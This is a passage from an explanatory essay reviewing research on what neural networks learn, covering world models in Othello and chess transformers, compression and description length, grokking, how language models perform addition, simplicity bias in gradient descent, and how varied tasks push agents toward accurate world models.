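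- how often the model gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state
- how often it gives different answers to two inputs that lead to different states

A model that generalizes by board position should score high on both. The Othello models tended to generalize by the set of legal next moves instead, so they treated two boards with different discs but the same legal moves as more or less interchangeable.

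The same paper describes a transformer that learned to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, including systems it had not seen. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The model did not need a concept of force to predict the orbits. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a regular path that a model could extrapolate from its shape, much as Kepler did before Newton.

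### Why the Othello model keeps squares it does not need

The decomposition explains how probes can recover nearly the whole Othello board even though the model generalizes as if only the legal moves mattered. Rofin and colleagues counted an occupied square as relevant at a given point in a game if changing the colour of its disc would change which moves were legal. They then measured how much each route had contributed to the representation of relevant and irrelevant squares.

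To make the measurement, the researchers had to train the same model twice. After the first run, they trained linear probes to find the direction in the activations that represented each square. They then repeated the run exactly, with the same starting parameters and the same games in the same order. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final value, and added up these contributions over all of training. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the totals, in arbitrary units.

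| Route | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the contribution of direct learning is indistinguishable from zero, but those of pre-caching and circuit sharing are positive, so the model still learns these squares, though less well than relevant ones. Probes read relevant squares more accurately at every layer, and the gap grows towards the last layers, where the activations have to produce the next move. Such a model will look fragile on a test that relies on irrelevant squares but sound on an average over the whole board.

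The explanation is convincing, but the measurements come from a single training run of a model smaller than the original, so the intervals don't measure how the results would vary between runs. To save computation, the measurements cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. But an independent experiment supports the explanation. When Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model without pre-caching, its representation of the board was much worse, its training was less stable, and it never predicted moves as well as the normal model.

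### From board games to language

The same team trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Blocking pre-caching, the preparation of information for later tokens, raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so pre-caching matters a good deal even in very simple prose. But blocking it hardly affected how well probes could read a word's part of speech or its grammatical role in the sentence. Direct learning contributed much more to these features than pre-caching did. Simple syntax seems useful enough for predicting the next word that a model learns it without any reward for preparing for later ones.

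The researchers tested whether the models' activations indicated how far into the original story an excerpt came. Unlike the other features, this one resulted more from pre-caching than from direct learning in the middle layers. The models saw only 64-token excerpts, so they presumably inferred the position from the plot, which takes more than one step.

Training a large model twice would cost too much, so for Gemma 2, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, the team used an approximation. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of separate features, many of which people can describe in words. They removed one feature at a time at a single position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For each feature they computed

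Q = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁,

where d₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the next token with and without the feature, and d₂, d₃ and so on are the divergences for the tokens after it. A high Q means that the feature mostly affects later tokens.

Q varied enormously among the 14,565 features that had a measurable effect. It was about 0.002 for a feature described as HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets, and about 13,700 for one related to class and method definitions in programs. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were overrepresented at both extremes. This fits the idea that predicting code requires both kinds of feature, since some symbols follow directly from the previous one while others depend on a structure opened many lines earlier. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a language model wrote the feature descriptions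 and another sorted them into categories, and because Q describes a feature's effects in the finished model, which may differ from the signals that built the feature.

Researchers can predict a model's later tokens from its current activations, but results for Gemma 2 suggest that this does not depend mainly on pre-cached features. Features with a high Q contributed less than others to a simple predictor of tokens up to five places further ahead. Rofin and colleagues take this as support for Wu, Morris and Levine's breadcrumbs hypothesis, that the features needed for the next token often happen to be useful for later ones too.

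### Board tracking in chess models

Chess models had seemed to repeat the early success with Othello. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on game records and argued from probes that the models represented the board and used that representation. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested this kind of claim more rigorously. They trained 24 chess models on random games and on games played by people or chess engines, including the human games that Karvonen had used. The models trained on the most data chose a legal move at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games.

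Each model then played Black against an adversary that made only legal moves but always picked the one most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The adversary eventually provoked one in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, and in about 39% of games against a model trained on 16 million human games. The second figure rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random moves, which led to a kind of position that the model's training data did not contain. The model's lower failure rate therefore depended partly on play staying close to the games it was trained on.

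The result most relevant to world models comes from another adversary, which chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the model relied on that board, these moves should have caused many mistakes. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the adversary succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. Of the illegal moves it provoked, 86% were illegal even on the board that the probe read off. Training a model to report the board alongside its moves made little difference to its soundness.

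Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards have little causal connection with the moves in most of their models. This contrasts with the Othello interventions, perhaps because Li and colleagues changed the activations from the middle layers onwards, while the chess probes read only the last layer. By that layer, a model may have finished using the board and merely retain a copy of it. The chess results are strong evidence that the models do not apply the rules soundly, but weaker evidence that they never use the board.

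Large language models show a similar gap between choosing a legal move and reporting the position. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the opening moves of 10,000 real chess games and asked it to write out the resulting position. They then played random sequences of four legal moves from the reported position and measured the share that were also legal from the true one. This share fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50, while the model's own next move remained almost always legal. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and the results depend on the prompt. Harang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that cannot write down a position may still keep track of parts of it.

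### Training that asks for more than the next state

If models learn only what their training rewards, changing the task should change what they learn. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested this in artificial worlds of 1,024 states connected by actions. In one world the actions are "left" and "right", and each undoes the other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They trained models on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the training data and this rule.

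Models that saw every intermediate state learned the training transitions perfectly and did no better than chance on the others. Making the model or the world larger, or training for longer, did not help. The likely reason is that such a model can do its task by looking up the current state and action in a memorized table, so the rule never improves a prediction during training. When the researchers hid the intermediate states, so that the model had to work out where two actions in a row would lead, average accuracy on the unseen transitions rose to 96% for three kinds of rule:

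- one action undoes another
- two actions give the same result in either order
- one action is equivalent to two others in succession

Neither method taught the models that repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

A similar change partly worked for pretrained language models with up to 4 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", they got about 1% of unseen facts that followed from the training facts right. With the wording "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", accuracy rose to 73% for facts about grandparents and 45% for facts about predecessors and successors. Accuracy also fell when an inference took more steps. In the artificial worlds, models trained on two actions at a time got 95% of transitions right when the transitions followed directly from the training data, but only 49% when the models had to infer another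 unseen transition first. Training on sequences of four actions raised the 49% to 95%.

These results help to explain why a model trained on Othello game records learns to represent the board. The records list moves but never show a position, so the model has to work out the position from the moves. Ordinary text presumably contains both facts that writers state repeatedly and facts that readers have to infer.

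Another option is to train models to predict several future tokens at once. This directly rewards features that help predict later tokens, whereas next-token training relies on pre-caching to develop them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on route-finding in small networks of nodes. It measured how similarly a model represented positions that had different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead. In random networks, the similarity exceeded a random baseline by 0.03 after next-token training and by 0.21 after training on two tokens at once. But two-token training could also teach connections that did not exist. In a simple example with only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, it strengthened a link from A to D because C and D both lead to E.

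### What a probe can and cannot prove

An accurate probe proves that the activations contain enough information to recover a feature. Its accuracy must still be compared with a baseline, because even an untrained Othello network retains traces of the moves, from which a nonlinear probe can get about three-quarters of the squares right. A powerful probe may also do some of the computation itself, working out the board from simpler information. Linear probes can do much less of this computation, which is why the relabelling by Nanda and colleagues strengthened the case for a board representation. A failed probe is only weak evidence that a feature is absent, since researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form, as they did when they searched for black and white discs.

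A probe can find a feature in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the feature and check that the predictions change accordingly, as in the Othello experiments. Even a successful intervention does not show that the model relies only on that feature. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the model had often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the model's representation of the board changed its predictions in these late positions too. The model seems to combine several mechanisms, which may be reliable in different positions.

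### Which of these features are byproducts

Features that arise from direct learning are not byproducts, because training favoured them for their own effects. Pre-cached features are not byproducts either, even though they are useless when the model computes them. Training calculates the loss on a whole stretch of text before it changes any parameters, so the error on "were" can adjust the activations at "keys" in the same step. Training can therefore favour features that only become useful later, much as natural selection can favour fat that an animal stores in autumn and uses in winter. Neither process needs a designer, although Wallace took delayed usefulness as a sign of one.

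Circuit sharing does produce byproducts. A mechanism that detects plurals where they help prediction will also detect them where they do not, just as male mammals have nipples because both sexes develop from the same early body plan. The feature's presence where it has no use is a byproduct, but the mechanism that computes it is not, because training favoured that mechanism for its effects elsewhere.

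By this standard, the model's representation of the Othello board as a whole is not a byproduct, because tracking discs helps predict legal moves. The representation of a disc that currently affects no legal move is partly a byproduct of circuit sharing and partly preparation for later moves, or pre-caching. The byproduct part seems to be larger in the measurements by Rofin and colleagues. For these irrelevant squares, the interval for circuit sharing is centred on 6.4 and the interval for pre-caching on 1.8, although the two overlap slightly.

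None of the three routes consistently rewards a rule that improves no prediction in the training data, such as the law of gravity in the orbit experiment. If a model learns such a rule anyway, it must be because gradient descent tends to reach solutions that include the rule over others that predict the training data equally well.

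## Abilities as byproducts of compression

A network can fit its training data with a list of answers or with a rule that generates them. According to the compression explanation, it tends to learn the rule because the rule is shorter. One procedure for adding produces "17 + 34 = 51" and every other sum, so a network with limited space does better to store the procedure than the individual sums. The procedure also works for sums that never appeared in the data, and on this account that ability is a byproduct of compression.

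The measure of compactness is description length, which adds up two lengths in bits:

total length = L(model) + L(data | model).

Addition modulo 113 shows how much a rule can compress a list of answers. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to specify, so the full list takes roughly 87,000 bits. A learner that uses only the fact that the order of the two numbers makes no difference can cut the list to 6,441 answers, or about 44,000 bits. The complete rule, written as the Python expression (a + b) % 113, has 13 characters and takes 104 bits.

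The last figure understates the size of the rule, because it leaves out the software that interprets Python. A neural network has no built-in instruction for adding two inputs modulo 113, so it has to construct one from its own operations. But it needs to construct the rule only once, however many sums the rule covers, while a list grows with every sum.

### Prediction and compression

The cross-entropy loss is already a count of bits. A technique called arithmetic coding turns that count into an actual compressed file:

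1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, in proportion to the probabilities that the model gives them.
2. Keep the part that belongs to the actual first token, and divide it among the possible second tokens in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the text. The interval that remains has a width P, which is the product of the probabilities of all the actual tokens.
4. Write down enough binary digits of the interval's midpoint to distinguish it from every other interval. This takes at most −log₂ P + 2 digits.

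The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a token with probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the file. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval of width 1/64, which takes 6 bits plus 1 bit of overhead. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. The overhead never exceeds 2 bits, however long the text is, so a model that predicts well also compresses well.

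Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove that the link also runs the other way, but only for a certain kind of compressor. A compressor is monotone, or order-preserving, if the compressed versions of texts come in the same dictionary order as the texts themselves. Arithmetic coding has this property. The theorem has two halves:

- If an efficient model's expected loss on a complete text is within δ bits of the minimum, it yields an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ + 2 bits of the minimum length.
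- If an efficient order-preserving compressor is within δ bits of the minimum length, it yields an efficient model within δ bits of the minimum loss.

The proof turns a compressor into a model by feeding random bits into the decompressor. A text that compresses to ℓ bits has a probability of at least 2^−ℓ of coming out, so texts that compress well are probable. Predicting the next token requires the total probability of all texts that begin in a given way. These texts are neighbours in dictionary order, and compression preserves that order, so the random strings that produce them also form a single block, and two quick searches find its ends. If compression did not preserve order, the strings could be scattered, and counting them could take impossibly long.

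In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), Delétang and colleagues had proposed a simpler conversion that estimates each token's probability from how much the token lengthens the compressed text. This works for any compressor, but lengths come in whole bits, so it cannot represent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 exactly. Mazor and colleagues point out that this rounding error recurs at every token, whereas it occurs only once in their own conversion.

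They also prove that order preservation is necessary if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers widely believe. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. If such functions exist, some data sources have an efficient compressor that reaches the theoretical minimum, while every efficient predictor has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the data. Yudkowsky's list of products followed by their prime factors illustrates this. A compressor that sees a whole line can store only the primes, because multiplying them recovers the product. A model that reads from left to right must encode the product first, and then it cannot predict the primes without factoring.

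The common claim that intelligence is compression is therefore too broad to explain what language models learn. Next-token training rewards a model for learning regularities it can use to predict text from left to right with the computation it has. The theorem also concerns only a model's outputs, so it applies equally to a model that looks up its answers and to one that works them out.

Language models compress text far better than conventional software does. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) gives figures of 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text for methods that use transformers and 2.58 for the standard program gzip. On a harder collection of text, the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek V3 reaches 0.55. That figure counts only the second part of the description length, the data given the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the model itself would take up about 1.3 terabytes.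 Delétang and colleagues found that language models could also compress images and speech, though less well.

### A network that memorizes before it generalizes

In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on some of the entries in tables for operations such as addition modulo 113. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but did little better than chance on the other entries. After much more training, their accuracy on those entries rose to nearly 100%. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

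Neel Nanda and a different group of co-authors worked out what one such network had learned in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on about 30% of the sums modulo 113. It arrived at a method that uses trigonometry:

1. The network represents each number a by the point on a circle at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores this point as cos ωa and sin ωa.
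2. It combines the points for a and b using the identities cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb and sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos ω(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

A circle suits the task because 113 steps lead back to the start. Moving 100 steps and then 50 more ends at the same point as moving 37. With a single value of k, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, barely less than the right one. The network therefore adds the scores for several values of k. A wrong answer that scores high for one value usually scores much lower for another.

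The sudden rise in accuracy came at the end of a gradual process. The network first memorized the training sums, then developed the circular method while still relying on memory, and finally lost the memorized answers. The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step unless the loss gradient offsets the shrinkage. Memorization needs separate adjustments for separate sums, while the circular method uses the same circles for all of them, so it can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Weight decay therefore removes the memorized answers once the circular method works.

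This matches the compression explanation closely, but it is a favourable case. The data follow a single exact rule, the network sees the same examples thousands of times, and the experimenters themselves added the pressure towards small parameters. The size of a network's parameters is also only loosely related to the number of bits needed to describe them. The task does not determine the method either, since other researchers found networks that had learned a different procedure for the same sums, which they named Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock method described above.

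### How language models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock method in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

The models represent numbers on what the researchers call a generalized helix. It combines a line, along which the numbers increase, with four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the ten-step circle gives its last digit, and its position on the two-step circle shows whether it is even.

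To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers replaced the first number in a sum with another. They then overwrote the activations at that number with those the helix predicted for the original number, and measured how much the model's score for the original answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they restored the full original activations and 3.1 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. GPT-J copies the helices for both numbers to the last position in the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14, combines them into a helix for the total in layers 14 to 18, and converts that helix into an answer in later layers.

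For integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0, the helix preserved less of what the model used than a generic nine-dimensional summary of the activations did. GPT-J also appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. It gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so it does not carry out the Clock method exactly.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and described their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They examined individual neurons, the units in the second part of each transformer layer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the models' arithmetic. In Llama 3-8B, 91% of these neurons followed simple patterns. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raised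 the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to a certain range of inputs. No single neuron determined the answer, but their combined effect usually gave the correct number the highest score.

When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums to which it applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Switching off the 25 neurons in each layer most relevant to a particular sum reduced accuracy almost to zero. The heuristics also explain some of the models' mistakes. Plenty of heuristics applied to the sums that Llama 3-8B got wrong, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support than they did for sums it got right.

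These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that takes its input from the ten-step circle responds to every number with a certain last digit. It looks like a heuristic when examined alone, but together with other neurons it could be part of the Clock method. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features matter but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

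*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the total and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The features for adding final digits also became active in texts that did not look like arithmetic, such as a citation in which the year of publication followed from the journal's volume number.

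None of these models seems to add by one compact rule. Their representation of numbers is compact, and they reuse parts of the mechanism in unrelated contexts, as the compression explanation predicts. But many partial rules overlap, and about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama 3-8B serve only that operation. Training did not replace the partial rules with a better method. In versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of partial rules throughout, and the neurons that remained in the final version already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution.

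A rough count also suggests that these mechanisms are not especially compact. Addition with totals up to 1,000 involves about half a million sums, and a list of the answers would take about 5 million bits. The 3,200 addition neurons in Llama 3-8B have about 39 million parameters. Many of these parameters are also used for other tasks, so the addition mechanism may be much smaller than that, but nobody has shown that it is smaller than the list.

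These results all concern sums that a model answers in one step, without writing out its work. Nikankin and colleagues also note that the models they studied treat a number like 226 as a single token, which hides the separate digits that the school method needs. Models that write out the steps or run a program can follow the exact rule in the text while their internal arithmetic remains approximate.

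### Whether gradient descent prefers short descriptions

Gradient descent minimizes the training loss, which does not measure the length of the model's description. If a network is large enough to memorize its training examples, it is therefore not obvious why training would produce a general rule instead. The compression explanation works only if something besides the training loss favours the shorter description.

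Large language models have to compress their training text partly because they lack the room to store it word for word. DeepSeek V3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token, which is about 45 times the size of its parameters. But this limit applies to the text as a whole, and sums make up so little of it that a model could memorize a great many of them and still have nearly all of its parameters left for other purposes.

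The novelty of the text matters more, because if a model reads most passages only once, memorizing a passage lowers the loss only if that passage or something like it comes up again. Each step of gradient descent still makes the current batch more probable, but later steps reinforce only the changes that also help with later batches. When data are repeated, memorized passages do come up again, so memorizing them lowers the loss. Badger and Neligeorge argue that a model generalizes worse if training drives its loss below the entropy of the training text, which is possible only if the model has memorized tokens that the preceding text does not determine. In their experiments, models that approached this level without passing it generalized better than models trained in the usual way.

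Networks may also favour simple functions before they see any data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs, for example, have 128 combinations and allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions, almost none of which can be described much more briefly than by listing all the answers. If a network were equally likely to start with any of these functions, a few training examples would give no information about the remaining answers.

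Mingard and colleagues found a strong bias towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, but the bias roughly halves the probability of each one, so the two effects cancel. By combining this bias with how well each function fitted the training data, they accurately predicted what networks learned through gradient descent. The bias therefore comes largely from the network's design and carries over to training by gradient descent. Certain unusual settings remove it, according to the paper's 2023 preprint.

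This is the best answer to the objection, though the evidence comes from tasks much simpler than language. What counts as simple also depends on the network. Exact addition is a short program on a computer with an instruction for adding, but a transformer that has to answer in one step may learn a collection of approximate rules more easily, as the arithmetic of the language models above suggests.

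Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measured the description length of trained networks with a prequential code, which never states the parameters. Suppose that Alice and Bob have the same images but only Alice knows the labels. She sends them in blocks. After each block, both train identical networks on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses the network's predictions to compress the next block. At the end Bob has all the labels and can reproduce the final network. The researchers define the regret as

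R = L_preq − L̂,

where L_preq is the total length of Alice's messages and L̂ is the final network's loss on all the labels. They interpret R as the number of bits that describe the network.

For addition modulo 113, a learner that needs 30% of the table to discover the rule accumulates about 26,000 bits of loss on those answers and almost none on the rest. A learner that only memorizes accumulates the full 87,000 bits. Both end up with a loss near zero, so the difference between them shows only in their regret.

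Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They compared each network's regret with its generalization gap, which is how much worse it does on new images than on its training images. The Pearson correlation was 0.92, and the rank correlations were 0.88 (Spearman) and 0.68 (Kendall). The Pearson correlation was also above 0.9 for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. An older estimate of the information in a network's parameters had a Pearson correlation of only 0.25 with the gap on CIFAR-10.

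The high correlation is less surprising than it looks because each block measures a network's loss on examples it has not yet trained on, so the regret consists largely of earlier generalization gaps. Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on test errors from the regret, but for deterministic training the limit does not rule out any error rate. The proof ignores only coincidences with a probability below 1/C, where C is the number of ways to divide the examples into training and test sets, and the probability that the test set contains only examples the network gets wrong is always at least 1/C. The evidence therefore shows that networks that compress their labels well also generalize well, but not that gradient descent searches for short descriptions. The researchers have not tested the measure on transformers or language.

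When a model is trained on each text only once during pretraining, the sum of its losses on successive batches is the length of a prequential code for the whole collection. Gradient descent does not minimize that sum, because each step uses only the current batch. But developers in effect select for a shorter code when they choose the designs and settings that make the loss fall fastest.

### What a short description leaves out

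If training favours short descriptions, a model should store less of what it can get elsewhere. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models with up to 750 million parameters on the same quantity of text from books, but varied how much of a book each model could see at once. Models trained with about 2,000 tokens of context scored highest on questions they had to answer without a reference text, and those trained with more scored lower. The researchers' explanation is that a model has less need to store a fact in its parameters if the preceding text usually contains it. The models trained with long contexts also had less practice at predicting from short ones, which could account for part of the decline.

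In smaller experiments, Uzunoglu and colleagues placed worked examples in the prompt and tested whether models would follow examples of a wrong rule. For operations on bits and strings, models trained with more examples relied on them more. For arithmetic modulo 10, the number of examples made no difference. The researchers take this to mean that models rely on the context only when doing so is simpler than learning the rule.

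Distinctions that contribute little to prediction should also disappear, as they would under the penalty on stored information that Dalla Riva analyses. Which of them go first depends on the loss saved per bit stored. Two states that the model could merge cost it

h(λ) = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂ (1 − λ)

bits to keep apart, where λ is the share of the time that the first of them holds. In the example of the lamp, which is on half the time, this cost is 1 bit and the saving is 0.53 bits. If the lamp is on only 1% of the time, the saving falls to 0.025 bits, but the cost also falls, to 0.081 bits. The model then saves 0.31 bits for each bit it stores, so the distinction has lost less than half of its value for money even though the saving is about 21 times smaller.

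By contrast, a lamp that is on half the time but rarely affects the wording still takes a full bit to store and saves almost nothing. A preference for simplicity therefore puts fairly little pressure on a model to drop rare states that are obvious in the text, and strong pressure to drop common states that seldom affect the wording. The order in which further distinctions disappear is hard to predict, because merging two states changes the value of keeping the others apart. If gradient descent's bias towards simplicity works similarly, the distinction between true and false statements may be at risk when both are fluent and plausible.

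## Varied data as the source of general abilities

A network trained on one narrow task can learn a shortcut that works in that setting but not in others. A bias towards short descriptions will not prevent this, because the shortcut may well be shorter than a general method. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue in *The interface theory of perception* (2015) that evolution often produces similar shortcuts, and they use dragonflies as an example. Dragonflies have to lay their eggs in water, which they find by looking for horizontally polarized light. Oil slicks and shiny tombstones reflect the same light, sometimes more strongly than water does, so dragonflies also lay eggs there, where the eggs cannot survive.

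According to the varied-data explanation, training on many different tasks reverses the advantage that shortcuts have on a single task. Suppose each shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and works for one task, while a general method takes 10,000 bits and works for all of them. Shortcuts for 10 tasks take 1,000 bits in total, which is less than the general method, but shortcuts for 1,000 tasks take 100,000 bits, which is ten times more. The explanation therefore relies on compression, or some other limit on what a network can learn, to favour the general method when there are many different tasks. It works only if the tasks have a method in common and a shortcut for one is little use for the rest.

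### Perception under one task and many

Hoffman and his co-authors tested the single-task case with simulated evolution. In their main illustration, an animal needs a resource, such as salt, but can have too much of it. The quantity runs from 0 to 100, the payoff is highest near 50, and the animal can see only four colours. One kind of perception assigns the colours to equal ranges in order, so yellow means 25 to 50 and green means 50 to 75. This is accurate but not very useful, because the payoff for either colour ranges from poor to nearly the best. Another kind uses one colour for the best quantities, around 50, another for the next best on either side, and so on. The animal can then see how good a quantity is, but not whether it is too little or too much.

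When accurate perception and perception tuned to payoff competed and reproduced according to their payoffs, the tuned kind routinely drove the accurate kind to extinction. Accurate perception had a chance of surviving only when the payoff rose or fell steadily with the quantity being perceived, which makes the two kinds nearly the same. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that human perception resembles a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like the circuits behind them.

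The animals in these simulations only do one thing. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) considers a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water but whose food lives in fresh water. If the frog sees fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, it can tell which pools suit its eggs but not which have food.

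To test the idea, they simulated populations of 1,000 agents that chose among 11 quantities of a resource and could see only two colours. Each agent knew which task it was doing, and could act differently on the same colour in different tasks, but it could not change how it saw the quantities. The researchers counted perception as accurate if a single cut divided the scale into a lower colour and a higher one. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks, each lasting 1,500 generations, and recorded how often accurate perception became the most common strategy:

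| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which accurate perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The tasks in these runs were random and often similar. In separate simulations with only two tasks, accurate perception won every time if the tasks' payoffs hardly overlapped, 91% of the time if they overlapped by half, and about 10% of the time if they were almost identical. So how different the tasks are can matter more than how many there are. But the standard of accuracy is low, since an agent that sees only "less" and "more" meets it.

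Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies a proof that covers both sets of simulations. Suppose that an agent represents two states of the world by the same code and has to estimate how much each is worth for various tasks. Merging the states adds an average squared error of

π₁π₂ / (π₁ + π₂) · E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²],

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the states w₁ and w₂, f gives a state's value for a task, and E averages over the tasks. For example, let fresh, moderately salty and very salty pools be equally common. For laying eggs, their values are 0, 1 and 0, so merging fresh with very salty pools costs nothing. If half of the frog's tasks are feeding, with values of 1, 0 and 0, the same merger adds an error of about 0.08. Merging any other pair also adds an error, so a frog that can afford three codes should keep all three kinds of pool apart.

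The optimal encoding thus preserves exactly the distinctions that affect some task in the mix. Adding tasks can only add to these distinctions. If there are too few codes to preserve them all, the frequent and consequential tasks determine which ones survive. The theorem about the lamp uses the same logic, with Dalla Riva treating every context in the training text as a task. The result holds only if a single encoding serves all the tasks. A pretrained model with fixed parameters meets this condition, but separate copies fine-tuned for separate tasks do not.

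An agent can keep the right distinctions, however, without having a general method. Berke and colleagues point out that if an agent can perceive more dimensions than it has tasks, it can devote separate dimensions to separate tasks and remain inaccurate in each. A large network's activations have thousands of dimensions, which give it much more room to specialize than a frog with two colours, so ruling out specialization presumably takes many more tasks.

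### Varied goals and models of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves a stronger claim, that competence at enough different goals requires knowledge of how the world changes. The theorem applies to agents in an environment with a finite number of states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some fixed probability P. The researchers call these probabilities a world model. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions.

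The agent's goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to repair a machine through a series of steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem assumes that the agent achieves each goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

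|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for sequences of 11 subgoals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible, the limit for 1,001 subgoals is 0.07, so even this agent must have fairly accurate knowledge if its goals are long enough.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time someone pushes it. The agent can aim for either at most k openings in n pushes or more than k, and its first action commits it to one goal. A good agent picks the more likely outcome, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often the door opens. The proof requires competence at only n such goals, so a fairly small set of simple tasks can force an agent to learn enough for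 many others. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on some tasks could in this way produce abilities at tasks the agent never trained on.

The result provably fails for agents that optimize only for the immediate outcome of an action. Such an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal without its choices revealing how likely each outcome is. If one button opens a door 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, the agent only has to choose the first, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 90% and 10%.

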